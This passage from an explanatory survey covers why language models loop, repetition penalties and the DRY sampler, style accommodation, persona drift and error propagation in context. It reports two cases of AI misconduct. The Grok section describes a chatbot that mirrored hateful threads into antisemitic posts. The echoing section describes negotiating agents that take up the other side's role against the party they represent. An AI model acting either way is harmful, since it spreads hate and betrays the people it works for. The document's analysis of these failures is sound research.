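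rep-2 = 1 − (number of different pairs) / (number of all pairs).

Rep-2 is the percentage of adjacent word pairs in a text that repeat an earlier pair. In "no no no no", two of the three pairs are repeats, so rep-2 is about 67 per cent. Li and colleagues sorted five text collections by rep-2, divided each into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on every part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, with rep-2 over ten times as high as in the training text.

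The parts could have differed in other ways, such as their subject matter, so Li and colleagues also trained models on whole collections while hiding 60 per cent of the repeated sequences from the attention heads. On Wikipedia articles, rep-2 in the output fell from 47 to 10 per cent. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38 per cent. Hiding the repeated sequences also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, from 22.0 to 28.3. That fits the earlier evidence that repeated names and terms are useful clues.

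Models also tend to repeat themselves more when their post-training data is more repetitive. Rep-2 in Llama 2's output fell from 48 to 15 per cent after training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers with little repetition. After training on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia articles, it rose to 54 per cent.

The other explanation attributes repetition to the trained network, particularly the components that copy. Both explanations can be true, because training on text produces those components. It is still an open question how far the text alone determines a model's tendency to loop. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models in September 2026. Each model saw only the last two tokens, and the program always selected the most probable next token. Vera Zúñiga started runs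 from 96 random pairs of tokens and counted how many settled into repeating a single token, such as a newline.

In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of runs ended this way, compared with 5 per cent in GPT-Neo-125M. Both are transformers of similar size, built by the same laboratory and trained on the same text collection, the Pile. The difference persisted in larger versions. Larger GPT-Neo models also tended to reach the newline token, but they usually went on to produce other tokens.

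Models of similar size trained on the same text can therefore produce different results on this test. But the comparison can't identify the cause, because the model families also differ in other ways, such as their tokenizers and training schedules. It can't refute Li and colleagues' experiments either, because Vera Zúñiga didn't change any model's training text. The test is also very different from ordinary use. Nine tokens of preceding text can change its results dramatically, and Vera Zúñiga did not check whether it predicts loops in normal output. The evidence that repetitive text encourages loops is stronger than any evidence about which properties of a network make it susceptible to them.

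### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for parts of the network that become active during loops. A neuron here is a single unit in an MLP block. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the next 30:

Δ = average activation after the start − average activation before it.

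The neurons with the largest Δ are the repetition neurons. Setting their activation to zero from the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings. Increasing their activation in normal text caused loops. Increasing the activation of random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so part of the repetition neurons' effect may come from disturbing the network. In one example, the model finished its current sentence normally and then began to copy text from before the intervention.

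Repetition neurons have a different function from induction heads. An induction head can retrieve what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, but a neuron can use only the information that attention heads have already brought to its position. Repetition neurons also become more active as a loop continues.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which push the model to repeat it, though this remains a hypothesis. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to recognise patterned strings such as XHXH from ten examples. Removing as few as three induction heads lowered its recall, the share of patterned strings it recognised, by about 75 percentage points on the letter tasks. Removing repetition neurons in the last layers lowered recall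 by up to 60 points. Removing those in the middle layers reduced repetitive output with only a small effect on recognition, so the middle layers look like a better place to intervene to reduce repetition.

### Why reasoning models loop

By 2025, loops were less of a problem in ordinary chat. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that leading chat models largely no longer needed a repetition penalty. But severe loops returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

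With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 per cent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on reasoning written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for its teacher. It looped on 51 per cent of hard problems and 13 per cent of easy ones. If the student had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

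They describe two ways this can happen. In the first, a useful step is hard to learn but going back is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restates an earlier fact 30 per cent of the time. A student that can't tell which of five possible steps is correct spreads the 70 per cent among them, giving each 14 per cent. Restating the fact is now the most probable choice. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student confuses n possible steps, each step receives

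(1 − p) / n,

and greedy decoding goes back whenever p is larger than this. Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a route-finding task with these proportions. It often moved back and forth between the start and the first junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 per cent of cases, when a random choice of route would have succeeded in 20 per cent.

In the second case, several steps are equally good, but the student slightly favours the same one every time it returns to the decision. On another version of the task, the transformer had the same favourite route on 80 per cent of consecutive visits to the junction. Its second choice was also the same on 60 per cent of visits, even though the program never selected that option, so the model's own earlier choices can't fully explain the pattern. A loop can begin without feedback from the context, but that feedback then makes the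 loop harder to leave. In a further experiment, making 1 in 1,000 training examples a loop was enough to make the probability of going back climb towards 1 once a loop had begun.

A higher temperature helps a model leave a loop but doesn't teach it the step it failed to learn. On a version of the route-finding task that included some exploration, the transformer still needed 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

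### Exact loops, collapsed lists and endless self-correction

Not every loop repeats the same string. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often failed when asked for long factual lists. They distinguish three failures:

- In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the length limit.
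- In a soft loop, the form of a list continues but its entries collapse into one answer. Asked for the 88 constellations, one model got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for numbers 48 to 88.
- In doom looping, the model spends thousands of tokens correcting itself about a fact it can't recall. The wording may change each time, but the model never settles on an answer.

Lazaridis and colleagues edited a small number of components in each model to reduce these failures. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed the tight and soft loops on the prompts used to choose the edit. Across four models, the chosen edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs on new prompts and random seeds. When the two larger models could produce longer outputs, their remaining failures shifted towards doom looping. An edit can stop a model from repeating a wrong answer,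 but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned.

### Repetition penalties

Developers can train a model to avoid loops, as Xu, Liu and colleagues did with artificial texts that repeated one sentence many times. A more common remedy is to lower the logits of repeated tokens while the model writes. *CTRL* (2019) introduced the best-known version, which divided the score of every token already generated by a number θ of about 1.2. Dividing a negative logit brings it closer to zero, though, which makes the token more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the form now in use. At each step, the program does the following:

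1. It lists the tokens that have already appeared in the output.
2. For each of them, it replaces the logit z with z/θ if z is positive, or with z × θ if z is negative. Typical values of θ are 1.1 to 1.3.
3. It applies softmax and selects a token as usual.

The strength of this penalty depends on the absolute values of the logits, which should not matter because adding the same number to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged. If θ is 1.25, a logit of 6 falls to 4.8, which divides the token's odds by about 3.3. If 10 is first added to every logit, the same token falls from 16 to 12.8, which divides its odds by about 25. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) measured this dependence in five models, and the damage to code and structured data in two more specialised ones.

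Penalties that subtract from the logit avoid the problem. A common formula is

z′ = z − α × count − β,

where count is the number of times the token has appeared. The frequency penalty α grows with each use, while the presence penalty β applies once to any token that has appeared at all.

All these penalties also suppress necessary repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues set θ to 1.30 in Gemma 4 E4B and asked it 30 times to write the same program in Rust, a programming language. In 22 cases the syntax got steadily worse until the output reached the length limit. Rust code needs the command "writeln!" repeatedly, but the penalty made it less likely, and the model wrote "writable!" instead, which doesn't exist. The same setting turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was unaffected, and the larger 31B model had no trouble with the Rust task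 even at 1.30.

A fixed penalty may also be too weak to end a loop. Chen and Wang show that subtracting 2 from the repeated token's logit raises the probability at which top-p locks from 0.9 to 0.985, and in many loops the token's probability is higher still. A frequency penalty over the whole context grows with each repetition, and it left no passage locked in their tests. But llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits how large the penalty can become.

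### The DRY sampler

The DRY sampler ("Don't Repeat Yourself") penalises the continuation of a repeated sequence, and leaves other reuse of the same words alone. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released it in 2024, and Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, later tested it. For each candidate token, the program does the following:

1. It finds the longest sequence at the end of the context that also occurs earlier and was followed there by the candidate. The length of this match is n.
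2. If n is below a threshold L, or if the candidate is a sequence breaker, it leaves the logit unchanged.
3. Otherwise it subtracts λ × b^(n−L) from the logit.

The defaults in llama.cpp are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and L = 2. If the context is "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. Granny Susie comes", with one token per word, the match for "tomorrow" is three tokens long, so its logit falls by 1.4. After a match of ten tokens, the penalty is about 70, which in practice rules the token out. Tokens that contain a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk are sequence breakers, which end a match so that the sampler does not penalise the repeated layout of a table or dialogue.

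Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a model extended a repeat of at least four tokens from earlier in the text. In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, DRY reduced the average rate from 12.4 to 6.5 per cent of steps, while the ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3 per cent. A control that changed logits equally often without looking for matches only reduced the rate to 12.1 per cent, so the matching was responsible for the improvement.

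In October 2026, Chen and Wang found a weakness in the breakers. If the longest stretch of a loop without a breaker has g tokens, and g is greater than L, the penalty can never exceed

λ × b^(g−1−L),

however many times the loop repeats. For a stretch of six tokens the limit is 4.3. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.9999, this penalty lowers it only to about 0.993, and top-p at 0.9 still removes every alternative. For eight tokens the limit is 13.1, which is usually enough. Chen and Wang inserted colons at regular intervals into passages that locked without DRY. At intervals of six tokens 61 per cent stayed locked with DRY, and at intervals of eight only 0.2 per cent did. The weakness affects structured data most, because its colons, quotation marks and line breaks leave only short stretches between them. In freely generated text from six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY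 had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

Chen and Wang's solution counts recurrences and ignores breakers. If the last 24 tokens have occurred c times before, each time followed by the candidate, the penalty is

0.8 × 3^(c−2), for c of at least 2.

The count rule's penalty triples each time c increases by one, from 0.8 at c = 2 to 21.6 at c = 5. Across 1,800 structured outputs from five models, DRY alone left 167 loops, 150 of which reached the length limit. Adding the count rule reduced this to 34 loops, none of which reached the limit.

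DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points in Chen and Wang's tests, because mathematical working often reuses expressions. Weidmann and colleagues found no meaningful loss on one of those sets, GSM8K, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models differ greatly in size, so DRY may lower accuracy less in large models, but neither group tested that directly. Replacing DRY's length rule with the count rule restored accuracy to the level without DRY, and only one of the 1,800 structured outputs looped to the limit.

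All of these samplers have the most difficulty when a user wants repetition. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat text word for word, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. On a stricter copying test with 160 attempts per model, DRY reduced one model's successes from 126 to 29 and another's from 120 to 17. With only the count rule, the two models succeeded 76 and 62 times.

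## Taking on the style and tone of the conversation

A language model can also pick up the length, vocabulary and mood of the text it is answering. People in conversation also tend to match each other's sentence length and small words, and a guest whose host says "couch" may stop saying "sofa". Linguists call this adjustment accommodation. One form of it is linguistic convergence, in which a speaker's wording and style become more like the other person's. Convergence is largely unconscious, but in 1991 Howard Giles and colleagues linked it to social and practical aims such as winning approval or being understood.

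Early experiments on language models looked at a narrower effect called structural priming. After hearing "the boy gave the dog a bone", a person becomes more likely to say "the nurse handed the patient a glass" instead of "the nurse handed a glass to the patient". Sinclair and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models show this effect too, and Jumelet and colleagues examined in 2024 how closely it resembles the human one. In 2025, Gonen and colleagues described a similar effect of meaning, in which models told that a person likes yellow became more likely to say that the person drives a school bus. The same year, Kandra and colleagues found that when two language models talk to each other, their sentence structures become more alike.

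### Models in other people's conversations

Unlike those studies, *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compared models with people replying to the same messages. It tested 16 models, the base and post-trained versions of four sizes of Gemma 3 and four sizes of Llama 3. The conversations came from three English collections: film scripts, radio interviews and everyday dialogues by language learners. Each model read at least five turns, then took over from one of the speakers, with a limit of 40 tokens per reply.

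The researchers measured how much each reply resembled the turn just before it. They did the same for the reply that the original speaker gave, and for a random turn from elsewhere in the collection, which shows how similar two turns are by chance. They used four measures:

- Length compares the number of words in the two turns.
- Function-word agreement compares how often the turns use nine classes of small words, such as pronouns, articles and negations.
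- Name overlap is the share of proper nouns that the two turns have in common.
- Token novelty is the share of words in the reply that the previous turn did not contain. A lower share means more convergence.

If the turns have a and b words, the length score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

For turns of 12 and 18 words, the difference is 6 and the sum is 30, so the score is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. A reply of 36 words to the same 12-word turn would score 0.5. The function-word measure applies this formula to the frequency of each class of words.

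The 16 models and three collections gave 48 cases for each measure. The table shows the share of cases in which the model converged more than each baseline.

| Measure | More than a random turn | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 62.5% |
| Function words | 92% | 10–56%, depending on the class |
| Name overlap | 100% | 35% |
| Token novelty | 85% | 79% |

These figures count only statistically significant differences, except for the 92 per cent, which counts any higher average. They leave little doubt that models adapt to the conversation. The evidence that models adapt more than people do is strongest for token novelty. In the everyday dialogues, about 76 per cent of the words in a human reply were new, compared with 66 to 69 per cent for the base models.

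The length result is much weaker. In the film scripts and radio interviews, the human replies were no closer in length to the previous turn than random turns were, so the human score there was easy to beat. The 40-token limit may also have helped the models, because it stopped them from giving the long answers that guests give to an interviewer's short questions. The published length scores for the film scripts and the radio interviews are identical to five decimal places for all 16 models, which is almost certainly a mistake. The radio interviews could account for as many as 16 of the 30 cases behind the 62.5 per cent.

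Post-training generally reduced convergence. In the everyday dialogues, 70 to 76 per cent of the words in post-trained models' replies were new, close to the human figure. Blevins and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages models to add information. Names were an exception, as post-trained models shared 4 to 7 per cent of proper nouns with the previous turn in the everyday dialogues, compared with 1.5 per cent for people and about 2 per cent for base models. Larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones on length, function words and names, but none of these trends was statistically significant.

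Some of the apparent convergence on function words comes from words that neither speaker used. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some" baby's breath, while the base version of Llama 70B asks whether the customer wants them delivered. The model's reply scores as closer to the customer's line because neither contains a quantifier such as "some". Base models used few quantifiers whatever the other speaker said, so they often matched by accident. By contrast, the post-trained Gemma 27B used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47 per cent of its replies, which made it seem to converge too little.

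### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In a follow-up study, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a measure that largely avoids this problem:

C = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature).

Suppose a chatbot uses a negation in 40 per cent of all its replies, but in 61 per cent of its replies to messages that contain one. Its score for negation is 0.61 − 0.40 = 0.21. Rarely using negations would not by itself raise a chatbot's score.

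Blevins applied the measure to conversations in eight languages from WildChat, a collection that ChatGPT users agreed to share. ChatGPT converged more than its users in all eight languages. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 on function words and 0.442 on common nouns, while its users scored 0.035 and 0.141. The users' scores were close to those of people talking to other people, which ranged from 0.020 to 0.036 for function words and from 0.103 to 0.132 for common nouns.

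The gap for nouns probably overstates the difference between models and people. Exchanges in WildChat were on average more than ten times as long as those in the human conversations, and a longer answer has more chances to reuse a noun from the question. Function words are better evidence of mirrored style because they depend less on the topic, and the gap for them is about twofold. The WildChat conversations are with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer assistants may behave differently.

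Neither ChatGPT's convergence nor its users' grew steadily as conversations went on. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people write shorter, blunter and less formal messages to chatbots than to other people. The two findings are compatible, because a user can have a plainer style with chatbots in general and still adjust it slightly from one message to the next.

### Why similar behaviour can have different causes

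A post-trained model may score the same as a person on one of these measures for a different reason. Converging helps people get along and understand each other, even when they are unaware of doing it. Blevins and colleagues attribute the models' convergence to pretraining, which rewards matching a document's style as well as its words, since most documents keep one style throughout. A model trained this way would match a user's style even if doing so had no social benefit.

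That explanation fits the findings that base models converge more strongly on most measures and that people and models differ across classes of words. But the researchers did not test it. Testing it would require training models on text whose style changes more often, much as Li and colleagues varied the amount of repetition in their training data. Post-training may also contribute if people prefer answers that match their own style.

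People's replies resembled their own earlier turns more than the other person's, and on most measures the models reproduced this pattern for the speaker they replaced. The models therefore distinguished between the two speakers rather than blending everything in the context into one style, at least when they had human turns from both to follow. Names were again an exception, since models were especially likely to repeat names from the latest turn.

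Blevins and colleagues worry that users will trust a model more when it adapts to them as a person would, even if it is unreliable, but they did not measure trust.

### Tone and content: Grok in July 2025

Matching a user's cheerful or brief tone seems harmless, but some tones convey opinions. A model that continues a sneering post about an ethnic group in the same tone will probably write something hateful, even if it copies none of the post's words.

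xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X, where users can tag it in a thread and receive a public reply. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts how some of them began. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler".

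xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later apologised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had added some outdated instructions to Grok's context. They stayed there for 16 hours. After a series of ablations, in this case experiments with parts of the instructions, xAI blamed three of them:

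- Grok should tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect that in its response.
- It should reply like a human and be engaging, without repeating information from the original post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread. The company said the instruction about tone in particular had made Grok follow earlier posts, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Musk similarly said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

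The second and third instructions were especially bad in combination, because they required Grok to match a post's tone while adding something the post did not contain. In a thread of antisemitic remarks, the easiest way to do both is to make a new antisemitic remark. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described in *No Grok No*, a model that has begun to write such things then predicts what a writer of those words would say next.

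It is hard to tell how much the instruction about tone contributed to the damage, because the instruction about political correctness pushed Grok directly towards offensive claims, whatever the tone of the thread. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the holiday weekend before. Czopek reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Another user whom Mowshowitz quotes pointed out that a recent change had removed warnings about relying on X posts. Writing before xAI disclosed the outdated instructions, Mowshowitz doubted that the new line about politically incorrect claims could have caused the behaviour by itself, and suspected that xAI had also trained the model further. He also warned that users can hide instructions in their messages to Grok, so a screenshot may not show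 everything it was responding to.

Several details don't fit simple mirroring. Engadget notes that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. CBS News reported that when users told Grok it had misidentified the person in the Steinberg posts, it admitted the error several times and then went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. A model that only followed the tone of the latest message should have changed its tone when people objected. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called the idea that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified".

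Other evidence supports part of xAI's account. The reports that Mowshowitz collected described this behaviour only in the public Grok, not in the private chat version. This suggests that the cause was something in the public version's setup, such as its instructions or the threads it was reading. xAI also kept a milder form of the line about politically incorrect claims, evidently because it did not consider that permission dangerous in itself. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised instructions still permitted such claims if empirical evidence supported them.

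xAI's ablations were the right kind of test, but its statement included no figures, either for the three instructions together or for each one separately. Outsiders can run similar comparisons when they know the instructions. The New York Times gave Grok the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) from several dates and compared its answers to 41 political questions, as reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. To measure the effect of the instruction about tone, researchers would need to give the same model the same threads with and without that line. Until someone does, the most that the incident supports is that telling a model to match the tone of hateful posts probably contributed to hateful replies.

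### Agents that take over their partner's role

A model can also lose track of which side of a conversation it is on. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied this in pairs of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks for someone. One agent was a customer and the other a seller, and they negotiated over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each had private instructions and goals, and saw only the other's messages.

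In one conversation, the hotel's agent quoted $160 a night for a room with late checkout. The customer's agent replied that it had saved the offer "for you" and asked if it could help with anything else. In another, a car buyer's agent offered to include a backup camera and set the price at $35,000, as though it worked for the dealer. The dealer's agent agreed and went to prepare the paperwork.

Shekkizhar and colleagues call this echoing. They paired each of 22 customer agents with each of three seller agents, and the 66 pairings produced more than 2,500 conversations. Different reasoning settings of the same model counted as separate customer agents. GPT-4o then judged whether either agent in each conversation had adopted its partner's language, views or aims.

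Echoing occurred in 5 to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 64 to 73 per cent in all three settings, and GPT-5 had rates of 2 to 10 per cent. GPT-4o's rate varied much more, from 17 per cent with industrial supplies to 58 per cent with cars. A model's size did not predict its rate, since the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5 per cent of conversations. Its rate was much higher in the medical consultation, at 30 per cent, although most other models echoed less there than in the sales settings. About 93 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, so a developer who counted only completed deals would have missed the echoing.

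The measured rate of echoing depends on which model judges the conversations. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91 per cent of a sample of 150 conversations. But on another sample, GPT-4o detected echoing in 28 per cent of conversations, while three other models detected it in 38 to 46 per cent.

An agent that echoes its partner seems to be imitating it, but may instead be returning to the role it learned in post-training. Phrases like "anything else I can assist you with" are typical of an assistant, whose job is closer to a seller's than to a customer's. Imitation alone should turn sellers into customers about as often as customers into sellers, but most of the echoing came from customer agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data contains more examples of the company's side of such conversations. Imitation and post-training could also act together if the seller's messages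 prompt the customer's agent to resume a familiar role.

Echoing usually started late, at turn 7.6 on average. Other research has found that models drift from their assigned roles as a conversation grows, which is called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself and drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that the model pays less attention to its original instructions as the conversation after them gets longer. The timing of echoing fits this hypothesis, but the stage of the negotiation could also explain it. By the seventh or eighth turn the agents were often closing the deal, when a customer's agent has to confirm terms and can easily slip into the seller's phrases. Comparing conversations of different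 lengths at the same stage of negotiation would help to separate the two explanations.

*SPASM* (2026) proposes wrong speaker labels as another cause. Chat models learn to expect labels that mark each message as the user's or the assistant's. If two agents share one transcript, those labels can be wrong for one of them, which then treats its partner's messages as its own. Once a small confusion enters the context, it grows over later turns. Wrong labels are less likely to explain the results in *Echoing*, because each agent there kept its own version of the conversation.

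Reasoning before each reply helped only slightly. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations and other models in 37.7 per cent, and more reasoning made almost no difference. Telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's success reduced echoing in some models but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requiring every agent to state its role in a separate field in each reply worked best, reducing echoing to 9 per cent. That figure covers only the GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the researchers could not test Gemini models in this format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate without the separate field.

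## Repeating mistakes that are already in the context

Errors in the context can lead a model to make more errors. The original errors may come from the user, examples in the prompt, another model's draft or the model's own earlier answers. Verbatim loops are an extreme case, but a model can also repeat an error in different words, for instance by writing a new solution that makes the same mistake as the last one.

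### False examples in a prompt

Early work looked at few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples before the question. Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews with the wrong labels, so that praise is labelled "negative" and complaints "positive". A model that imitates the examples will label the eleventh review wrongly too, even if it would have labelled that review correctly without them.

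Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for where in the network this goes wrong. They converted the model's internal state after earlier layers into predictions, which shows the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Correct and incorrect examples led to similar answers in the early layers. The answers diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with false examples fell from layer to layer. They call this overthinking, though it does not involve written reasoning. They traced part of it to "false induction heads", attention heads in late layers that copy false information from the earlier examples. Ablating these heads reduced the overthinking.

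The model may not be at fault in such a case, because ten reversed labels in a row could mean that the user wants reversed labels. Errors in a model's own earlier work are easier to judge, because the instructions define the right answer.

### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that is easy to do once but hard to keep doing. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the totals after these two words are 88 and 57. The models had to give each total without writing out their reasoning first.

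All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn but became less accurate as the task went on. They could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers for many turns with hardly any mistakes, so the difficulty was keeping a running total. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one early mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

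The decline in accuracy has two possible causes. Models tend to get worse as the context grows, whatever it contains, and a longer run also contains more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. The history was the same length each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors in it.

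Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This second effect is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

Three larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all of them got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is in-context learning from wrong answers. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at predicting likely continuations.

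Reasoning before each answer made a much bigger difference. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as they were after a correct history. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in the context. The program also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, which may make the model work on each turn more independently.

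Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not have this effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Gemma 3 models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context, so the researchers had to write artificial reasoning with errors in it. Those errors may differ from the ones a model would make itself.

A wrong total can also persist without any self-conditioning, because each new total builds on the last. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models had to keep a running count during a long task while the researchers inserted blocks of other text. The count never went wrong without the blocks, but it failed in all 20 runs with them, and in one condition 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Errors in handling individual lines stayed below 1 per cent. Most of the wrong counts were therefore probably old errors carried forward, which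 is why it matters that Sinha and colleagues score only the change in each turn.

### How a small error rate grows

A simple formula gives a feeling for the growth. If the error rate is q at the first step and each step raises it by a proportion c, the rate at step t is

q(1 + c)^(t − 1).

With q at 1 per cent and c at 0.1, the error rate at step 20 is 0.01 × 1.1^19, or about 6 per cent. Over the 20 steps the model makes 0.57 errors on average, compared with 0.20 if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent.

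This approximation uses invented numbers and isn't fitted to any model's results. It breaks down by step 50, where the error rate passes 100 per cent. It also raises the rate at every step, although in a real run self-conditioning can't begin until the model has made a mistake. The chance of completing all 20 steps without a mistake is therefore still 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, but after the first mistake another becomes more likely.

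Long chains demand very low error rates even without this effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse systems that check each intermediate result, retry if it fails and keep the first one that passes. If a proportion α of the accepted results is wrong at each step, and nothing later repairs them, the chance that all N results are right is at most

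(1 − α)^N.

For a chain of 100 steps to be right 95 per cent of the time, α has to be below about 1 in 2,000. Allowing more retries makes it more likely that some result passes the check, but it doesn't lower α, so the results that pass are wrong just as often.

### Contextual drag

The history in the running-total task contained only wrong numbers. Developers often give models much more than that, such as a complete draft solution to improve. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, studied what happens when the draft is wrong. They tested 11 reasoning models on 8 tasks: four sets of problems from the mathematics contests AIME and HMMT, two collections of multiple-choice questions, a test of reasoning about computer code, and a number puzzle called the Game of 24. The experiment went as follows:

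1. Open models solved each problem with nothing else in the context. For each task, the three best models supplied the drafts.
2. The researchers kept only problems on which those three had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME24, the 2024 contest.
3. Each model then answered every problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. When there was a draft, the prompt told the model to check it step by step, give a verdict and write a correct solution.

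The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME24 for six of the models.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

With one wrong draft in its context, GPT-5 lost one correct answer out of 160. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, went from 83 correct answers to 28. The two strongest models were still affected, however. With one draft, GPT-5 lost about 6 percentage points on both AIME25 and HMMT25. To save money, Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on the contest problems, so those models' performance on the other four tasks is unknown.

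Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the contest problems and often more elsewhere. In the Game of 24, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 78 per cent to 43 with one wrong draft and to 25 with two. There were a few exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B's score on HMMT24, which rose slightly from 22 to 27 per cent with two wrong drafts.

When Cheng and colleagues left out the instruction to check the draft, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3 per cent on AIME24 with one wrong draft, rather than 17.5, so more than two-thirds of its fall depended on that instruction. They note that checking makes answers longer, which may itself lower scores. Other models reacted differently. Nemotron-32B scored about the same on AIME24 with and without the instruction, and it did worse without it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 partly reflects how the two models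 respond to being told to check.

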